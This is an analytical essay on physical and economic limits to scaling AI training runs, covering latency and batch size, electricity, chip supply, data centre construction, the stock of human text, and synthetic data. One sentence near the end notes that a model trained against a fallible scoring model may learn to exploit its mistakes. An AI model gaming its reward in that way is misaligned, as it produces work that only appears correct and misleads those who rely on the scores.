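By December 2026 no run of known length had reached nine months, and the early end of Epoch AI's range had passed. Epoch AI's trend implies that the largest runs should now last about seven and a half months, but developers of the leading closed models have published little to confirm this. Most known run lengths are for older models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, and GPT-4 reportedly took about 100. OpenAI Five, at 180 days, is still among the longest runs on record, so the nine-month limit has not really been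 tested.

The best length may also have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text from OpenAI's own codebase. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Part of this speed-up could come from larger runs, which would not change the software rate. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, the research organisation that published the analysis, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, g has risen and the best length has fallen below nine months. Mowshowitz also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI tested on a small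 amount of text.

### How much computation fits into one run

Some steps in training must happen one after another, which limits how much computation fits into a run of fixed length, however many chips a developer has. Developers therefore cannot wait until the last moment and finish the run in a few hours on an enormous cluster, even though that strategy would follow from the 1/g argument if they could rent any number of chips for any period.

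A model trains on text in batches. Chips can work on different parts of a batch at the same time, but at the end of each batch the training program works out the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce the error) and updates the model before the next batch starts. Within a batch, the calculation must pass through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. A run therefore takes at least

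τ · n · D/B

where τ is the minimum delay per layer, n is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and B is the number of tokens in a batch.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated each part. A layer involves four matrix multiplications in sequence, and the program goes through them twice, for a total of eight. Each takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100 chip, according to measurements in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). Sharing each result among the eight chips of one server adds about 9.2 microseconds. This comes to about 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120. It then assumed a run of nine months, a batch of 60 million tokens (the rumoured size for GPT-4), 20 training tokens per parameter, and a number of layers that grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters. Under these assumptions, the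 largest model that fits has about 700 trillion parameters and takes 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. It would have some 900 layers, so each batch would take at least a tenth of a second, and the run would need about 230 million batches, one after another.

A cluster of that size would have to split each multiplication across many servers. With 300 million H100 chips, Epoch AI estimated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. After allowing for uncertainty and for batches that grow with the model, it estimated a ceiling of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

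### Why developers cannot simply enlarge the batch

Larger batches mean fewer steps, so the ceiling depends on how large a batch can usefully be. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why the benefit runs out. Each training example gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient. Averaging over a small batch leaves a lot of noise, so doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. Once the batch is large enough that its average nearly equals the true gradient, doubling it again mostly wastes computation. McCandlish and colleagues approximated the size at which this changeover happens by the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

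B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients of single examples. The critical batch size is the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. In their model, a developer who goes from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but uses 5.5 times as much data and compute.

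The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batches reached tens of thousands of examples in image recognition and millions of time steps in Dota 2. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, trained on up to three million time steps at once. Noise also grows as the model improves, because its remaining errors are harder to learn from. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore conjectured that the useful batch size grows in inverse proportion to the model's removable error, which would make it grow roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI called its own use of this rule speculative.

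*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula fitted by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Using this formula in Epoch AI's calculation, with a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, would raise the ceiling from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 2 × 10³³. But the paper applied the formula to runs of at most 152 billion tokens, more than 100,000 times smaller than the run it would have to describe here, so the higher ceiling is no more reliable than the lower one. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) questions whether the noise scale is a meaningful guide for language models and measures the critical batch size directly instead. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), measurements of this kind show that the critical batch size starts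 small, grows rapidly during training and then levels off, and that the simplified noise scale can be too low by orders of magnitude.

The ceiling is very sensitive to this uncertainty. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, a tenfold larger batch or a tenfold shorter delay per layer raises it about 38-fold, and halving the number of layers roughly triples it. Engineers could try to shorten the delay by connecting servers directly or putting more chips in each server. Meta rewrote its communication software for Llama 3.1 and claims to have saved tens of microseconds at a time. Some experiments have removed up to half of the middle layers of a trained model with little loss of performance, though nobody knows whether developers could leave those layers out from the start. Batches do have to follow one another, but the figure of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP is a forecast of how well engineers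 will work around that constraint.

No training run has come close enough to the limit to test it. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a six-thousandth of the low end, 3 × 10³⁰. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from there, it would reach the low end around the end of 2030 and 10³² FLOP in early 2033. Epoch AI expected shortages of electricity and chips to limit training runs first, at around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

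## Electricity and chip supply

The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP figure comes from a 2024 report in which Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. A run of that size would continue the trend and be about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch AI examined four possible limits on this growth: electricity, chips, training text and latency. For electricity and chips, it estimated how much one developer could get, assumed a run of two to nine months, and calculated the largest run this would allow.

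| Supply in 2030 | Available for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first and chips second. The estimated ranges overlap heavily, so this order depends on their central estimates.

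### From FLOP to gigawatts

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power needed. Chips had been doing about 28% more work per watt each year, which would make them four times as efficient by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, a coarser format that roughly doubles the work per watt. Runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would last three times as long and spread the same work over more days. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing the 5,000-fold increase in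 compute by 24 gives about 200 times the power of Llama's cluster, or roughly 6 GW.

The assumption of longer training runs is the weakest part of this estimate. Three times Llama's 72 days is 216 days, longer than any training run whose length is known. If runs stayed at 72 days, the power requirement would be about 17 GW.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI a year later and was less optimistic about run length. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) assumes that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs lengthen by 10–20%. The power for the largest run then grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 4–16 GW by 2030. EPRI did not model whether utilities could supply that much and thought the upper end less likely to be achievable. It also noted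 that if runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters.

### How much power one developer could get

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power available to a single campus on contracts and plans. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a campus of up to 5 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard.

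For a training run spread over several sites, Epoch AI started from total US data centre capacity, which was about 40 GW and would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Non-AI data centres, growing at 8% a year, would need 60 GW of that. This would leave 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW of 2023. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 GW.

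The 30 GW figure is the difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to changes in either. Epoch AI considered total growth of between 10% and 30% a year achievable. With the figure for ordinary data centres unchanged, 10% leaves about 12 GW for AI and 30% leaves about 134 GW. The growth rates came from utilities' plans and analysts' projections, so the result is itself a forecast, based on what power companies expected to build. Epoch AI acknowledged this, noting that a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get far more.

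### How fast AI data centres grew

Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025, running all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers would take about 30 GW worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. If power use was distributed like compute, the US share was about 22 GW, compared with about 6.5 GW on the 2024 projection's US path from 3 GW in 2023 to 30 GW in 2030.

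The US figure of 22 GW is probably too high. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. Its *AI Chip Sales* gives a multiplier of roughly two, which would lower the figure to 17 GW. *AI Chip Sales* also notes that delivered chips may take time to come online.

Estimates based on electricity consumption are lower still. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that AI used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024, or about 7 GW on average worldwide. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity, which would put capacity in 2025 at 13 to 18 GW worldwide and 10 to 13 GW in the US. Even the lowest of these estimates is well above the projected path. In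 two years the US had built between a third and three quarters of the capacity Epoch AI had expected by 2030.

It may have built the rest in 2026. Epoch AI's satellite and permit data now cover 99 sites totaling 20.4 GW. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute. If the larger set covers a similar share, the world has about 45 GW and the US has a little over 30 GW.

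Later forecasts kept rising. EPRI assumed 5 GW of US AI capacity in 2025 and expected more than 50 GW by 2030. By July 2026, Ostrovsky's Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, put the 2030 figure at up to 100 GW if the trend continues.

Forecasters have also overestimated electricity demand. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected in Forbes that half of US electricity would power the digital economy within a decade. In 2023 data centres used 4.4% of it, according to EPRI. Home and office computers add to that, but the total is nowhere near half. Computers have become 30–55% more energy-efficient every year since 1950, which has absorbed much of the growth in their use. Training compute for leading AI models is growing four- to fivefold a year, too fast for efficiency gains to offset, so the power used for training keeps rising.

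### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The scarce inputs were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. Making the processors themselves was less difficult, since the two million H100s expected in 2024 would take up only about 5% of the suitable production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a month by the end of 2024.

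Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30–100% a year, and that one company would own 10–40% of the world's AI compute and could use about 80% of its share for training. These assumptions gave a central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI also calculated a figure closer to an upper bound. If TSMC devoted all of its most advanced production to AI chips until 2030, the largest training run would be between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

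According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so manufacturers sold roughly 13 million that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2029, the world would have about 870 million H100-equivalents. A company that could put 26% of them into one run, the share used in the power estimate, would have about 225 million, or about 47 million if sales growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year.

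Both results fall within the range of 20 to 400 million, which is so wide that little short of a collapse would produce a result outside it. Either result would be enough for the training run that Epoch AI called feasible.

A collapse in chip supply looks unlikely, but there are shortages. The IEA reported in April 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain. Even so, Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of Google-designed chips from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that power would be the first limit, but with memory this scarce, that may no longer be true.

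### Whether electricity is holding developers back

The best evidence that electricity supply is a binding limit is the wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) reports that US connection requests for 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. A new transmission line takes about ten years to build. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy.

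Many developers have tried to avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas, but the 2026 evidence on this approach is mixed. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the planned US projects with on-site gas had started clearing land or building. The plants also have to be 30–70% larger than the load they serve, because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second. A 6 GW training cluster would therefore need between 8 and 10 GW of generators.

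Local opposition to data centres has grown as well. Legislators in at least six US states had introduced bills to pause their construction by February 2026, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting among the tightening constraints.

However, developers can afford to pay a great deal for power. Epoch AI calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000, while building enough gas capacity to run it would cost $1,500 to $4,000 and operating that capacity about $2,000 more. Together, these expenses would add at most 20% to the cost of the hardware, or about 40% by 2030, because newer chips use more power per dollar of hardware. The US has also built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of capacity between 2000 and 2010.

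Ostrovsky expects supply to follow demand for this reason, and cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Solar plants take less than two years to build, but batteries last only a few hours, which limits how far a data centre can rely on solar power. The existing grid could also supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down for about 22 hours of peak demand. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

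So far, shortages have pushed developers towards other power sources and sites but have not stopped overall growth. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and about 0.8 GW by November. Developers have partly bypassed the limit on grid connections, but it is much less certain that these workarounds can grow enough. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre power worldwide by 2030, and even the upper figure is about a quarter of Ostrovsky's 100 GW for the US alone.

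### Training across many sites

A developer who cannot get 10 GW at one site could split the training run across several. Epoch AI worked through an example with 23 existing gas plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. In the example, each plant has a data centre beside it, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre connects the data centres.

Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch. The sites would then combine their gradients and update their copies before starting the next batch, so the run is practical only if this exchange takes much less time than the computing. Epoch AI assumed a model of 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. A 100-day run would process about 1.8 million batches, one every 4.8 seconds. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the gradients brings the total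 exchange time to about 220 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The run would therefore take at most 5% longer than on one campus.

The network linking the data centres would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build them. Developers already train models across separate sites on a smaller scale. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia has tested the method with two sites 1,000 km apart.

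The example depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI took from the same kind of extrapolation that makes the latency limit so uncertain. With batches of 60 million tokens, as in the latency estimate, each would have to finish in about a quarter of a second, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds could nearly double the length of the run. More fibre would shorten the exchange but could not remove the 24 milliseconds, which would still add about 9%. Splitting a run therefore adds little time if large batches work well, but could slow it noticeably if they don't.

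The example is also a check on the 2024 calculation. With 2025 hardware, 10 GW for 100 days is enough for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Getting 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from 6 GW in 216 days would take chips about three times as efficient, which means improving by 25% a year for five years. Chips have been improving by 26–40% a year, so this part of the power estimate looks sound.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find one, because a network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits from many authorities. Utilities may prefer several smaller sites. They worry that a customer such as OpenAI could go bankrupt and leave them with an unused power line, and small contracts are easier to replace than one very large one.

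The largest single sites are already at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in early November at 1,037 MW. It put Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI site in Memphis, at 946 MW. Another Epoch AI page gives 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, a difference within the error Epoch AI reports for such estimates. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling adds at least 20%. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. A 6 GW training run would need either several sites or one much larger than any Epoch AI now tracks.

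### Construction times

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A large data centre with its own power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project. Investors would also want to see returns from one project before they paid for the next, so a delay to one would hold up the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. With the delays included, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035.

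The estimate was loose. A later passage of the essay puts the added delay at eight months and allows that it might be four. The essay also predicted that training compute would keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers would give training a larger share of their chips. The claim therefore concerns a company's total compute, which shows no slowdown yet. Growth in the compute sold each quarter had already fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to the present 2.5-fold when the essay appeared. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its compute grew fourfold a year, or about 2.7-fold when measured in dollars, which is slightly faster than the essay assumed.

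Individual projects have taken about as long as the essay expected, or less. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that developers can build a gigawatt site in 2.1 years. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which the essay expected in late 2029 or 2030, should now have 1.6 GW of computing equipment in 2028. But investors, including Anthropic's lenders, have so far paid for the next project before the last one showed a return, while the essay expected them to wait.

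Plans for the largest sites suggest a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, and Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, a doubling time of about 11 months. The record for power has doubled every ten months, but the planned increase from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW to Fairwater's 2,263 MW by spring 2028 implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch AI's list misses some projects, and developers may speed up others. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most sites that could hold the record in mid-2028 must already be under construction. Developers can still build more sites at once, so slower growth of the largest site need not slow growth in total capacity.

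### How efficient chips can become

Turbines, queues and memory factories limit what people can build by a certain date. Physics sets limits that no amount of money or time can change. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

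Nvidia's B200 chip, the successor to the H100, draws 1,000 watts and performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one discards about eight bits, which requires at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The B200 uses roughly ten million times that. Real circuits also erase many intermediate results. If they erase a thousand bits per operation, the chip still uses about 75,000 times the minimum energy for erasing that many bits.

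Under the Landauer limit, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that erases eight bits per operation would need at least 1.3 megawatt-hours, about what 44 American households use in a day. The run in Epoch AI's calculation would draw 6 GW for 216 days and use 31 million megawatt-hours. Like Lloyd's bound on the universe, the Landauer limit is solid but of little use for planning. It applies only to erased information, so computers that erase nothing could in principle avoid it.

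Conventional chips will reach their efficiency limit much sooner, because they also use energy to charge wires and switch transistors reliably, and some current leaks away. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that such chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. If efficiency improves by 26–40% a year, that would take 16 to 23 years. EPRI also expects no such limit to bind for at least another decade. The calculation for 2030 already assumes a fourfold improvement, which leaves a factor of 50. That would allow a training run of about 10³¹ FLOP on the same 6 GW, and a larger one would need more power or more time.

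## The supply of human-written text

Companies can build more chips and power stations, but the supply of human-written text is limited, and language models get most of their early training from predicting that text. Several researchers have tried to calculate when the largest training datasets would contain all of it. The best-known attempt has two versions, published two years apart, whose estimates of the supply differ by a factor of about thirty.

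### The 2022 estimate

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, separated high-quality text from the rest of the internet. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed a filter such as an editor, peer review or the votes of many readers. They estimated the number of words in digitised books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). These three sources made up 30–50% of the datasets developers used, so dividing their total by that share gave an estimated stock of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

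The largest dataset at the time held about 2 trillion words. Datasets were doubling every 15.8 months, a continuous growth rate of 0.53 a year, while the stock grew by 4–5% a year. Because the stock grows too, its rate has to be subtracted in the formula for crossing dates:

T = ln(9/2) / (0.53 − 0.04) ≈ 3 years

Counting from October 2022, datasets would have used up the stock in late 2025. Villalobos and colleagues' own probabilistic projections put the median date earlier, at mid-2024 (90% range mid-2023 to late 2025) if datasets kept to their past trend and early 2024 if they grew with computing power. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that high-quality text would "almost surely" run out before 2027 if trends continued. For ordinary web text, the medians were 2032 and 2040 respectively.

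Villalobos and colleagues cite a more pessimistic 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who estimated that there would not be enough good text to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

The weak point was the division by 30–50%. It counted web text only in proportion to books, papers and code, so the number of books in the world limited how much of the web the estimate treated as usable. Yet Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole internet held between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words. They listed better filtering of this material, synthetic data (text that models generate), other media and more efficient learning as reasons their estimate might be wrong, but they included none of these in the calculation.

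### Why the 2024 version is thirty times larger

The new version appeared in June 2024. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, which summarises it, puts the usable stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The summary gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used the whole stock.

Two findings from 2023 account for most of the change in the estimated stock of text, which had been about 10 trillion tokens. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five, to between 100 and 250 trillion.

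The multiplier for repeated passes is the less certain of the two. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that. According to a comment under the forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, their runs covered at most 900 billion tokens in total and their largest models had 9 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 30 times as many tokens. Nobody has published a test of repetition at the scale where text would run short, so any estimate of the stock that counts repeated passes is partly a forecast.

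The date also depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A run with D tokens and r tokens per parameter therefore takes

C = 6D²/r

Fitted scaling laws suggest that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a given amount of training compute. Developers often use many more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter. The table applies the formula to a dataset of 300 trillion tokens.

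| Tokens per parameter | Training compute that would use the whole stock | Date by which Epoch AI expected this |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP (Epoch AI's own figure is 5 × 10²⁸) | 2028 |
| 100 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

Developers can therefore postpone the date when the text runs out by building larger models, which cost more to serve. Epoch AI calculated that even after that date, adding parameters alone could deliver gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before they level off.

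### How large the datasets became

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the size of their datasets, so this comparison uses more open models. The figures below for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 come from Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, and the figure for Thinking Machines Lab's first open model comes from Willison's *Inkling* (2026). The total for Llama 4 comes from Meta. The rest come from the developers' reports, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* and Microsoft (2026).

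| Model | Year | Pre-training tokens | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | Text |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Over 30 trillion | Text, images and video |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | Text in 119 languages |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | Text |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | Text, almost half of it synthetic |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | Text |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | Text and code written by people |
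| Inkling | 2026 | 45 trillion | Text, images, audio and video |

At 0.8 words per token, the 2022 estimate of high-quality text comes to about 11 trillion tokens, and the top of its range to about 21 trillion. Qwen3 used more than either in May 2025. Large token counts can include synthetic or repeated text, but Microsoft excluded synthetic data from pre-training for MAI-Thinking-1, which makes that model a cleaner test. More than half of its data was code, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is at least 15 trillion tokens of code, while the upper estimate in 2022 for all public code was 4.2 trillion words, or perhaps 8 trillion tokens. MAI-Thinking-1 therefore exceeded the 2022 limit with the kind of text the limit was meant to count.

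No model with a published dataset has reached the 2024 limit. Qwen3 used 12% of the central estimate and about a third of the low one. The Chinese developer MiniMax announced in June 2026 that it could now scale its training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens, but that figure includes images and video.

If text datasets had kept doubling every 15.8 months after Qwen3, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in spring 2027, 300 trillion in mid-2029 and 1,000 trillion in late 2031. But published dataset sizes stopped growing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out about a year after Qwen3 and was trained on slightly less text.

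Model size is a better explanation than scarcity, since good web text was available in bulk. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, reports that the start-up Essential AI publicly released a dataset of 24 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for each token, so it trained on roughly 670 tokens per active parameter. By the formula above, its pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. A developer has little reason to collect ten times as much text for a run that small. At the same ratio, however, a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use the entire 300 trillion tokens, so developers of the largest models may already have had to plan around the limit.

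### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that pre-training as developers then knew it would end. He argued that computing power kept growing but there was only one internet. Comparing data to fossil fuel, he said the world had reached peak data. Elon Musk went further in early 2025 and claimed that AI training had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects both statements as the wrong way to think about what is happening.

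Sutskever's statement failed within months as a claim about the amount of data in use. Llama 4 and Qwen3 each trained on about twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1. Pre-training did not end either, and its gains sped up in 2026, according to an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham.

Sutskever was more accurate about where progress would come from. He named agents (models that act over many steps), synthetic data and extra computation when a model answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months earlier, and most developers followed in 2025. Published text datasets have stayed roughly the same size since then, while capability has risen quickly.

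### New sources of training data

Arcee AI used models to generate more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's dataset, covering web text, code, mathematics and reasoning. Microsoft refused to do this, arguing that a model trained on another model's output takes on traits of that other model. Both companies trained capable models, so synthetic text looks useful but not essential. In 2024 Epoch AI had described synthetic data as reliably helpful only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding, which turned out to be the domains where models improved most.

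Mathematics and coding problems stand out because a computer can check the answers. A program can run code against tests, or compare a number with the known solution, and reward the model when it succeeds. The model's own attempts become training data, so nobody has to write an example solution. DeepSeek applied this kind of reinforcement learning to separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, then trained one model to reproduce all their skills. Microsoft's post-training data included more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than 160,000 coding questions.

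Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* reports that Thinking Machines Lab collected over 30 million attempts for Inkling and spent most of its post-training compute on reinforcement learning. Even at 10,000 tokens per attempt, 30 million attempts would total 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's pre-training data. Checkable tasks have therefore not replaced human text by volume, but models can learn something from them that they would learn slowly from more text, even though a reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong carries very little information.

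The approach requires a checker, which many tasks lack. Raschka forecast in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers would extend it beyond mathematics and code in 2026, partly by having a second model score the first model's explanations. The scoring model can make mistakes, which the model in training may learn to exploit.

Images, audio and video add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that several trillion images were online. Epoch AI counts an image, or a second of video, as roughly 30 tokens, so the images alone add more than 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's 2030 report included such material in its data limit of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Counting tokens measures the size of the data rather than its usefulness, and it is unclear how much a model learns about law, for example, from photographs. MiniMax says its experiments showed that sequences mixing text with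 images improve a model more than people commonly assume.

### Whether synthetic data ruins models

The supply of human-written text would not matter if models could learn without limit from their own output, but a well-known result seemed to rule this out. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

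When models are trained on other models' output, rare material disappears first because of sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of a million documents will leave the fact out with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The next model, trained on that sample, then has no example of the fact and cannot pass it on. Each model also adds its own errors to those it inherited.

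The experiment discarded the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could work out the result exactly. If each generation replaces the last, the noise accumulates in full, and the error after n generations is n times the original. If each generation is added to everything before it, the n-th makes up only 1/n of the data and contributes 1/n² of the original error. The total is then

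1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many generations follow. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models and in models that generate images and molecules.

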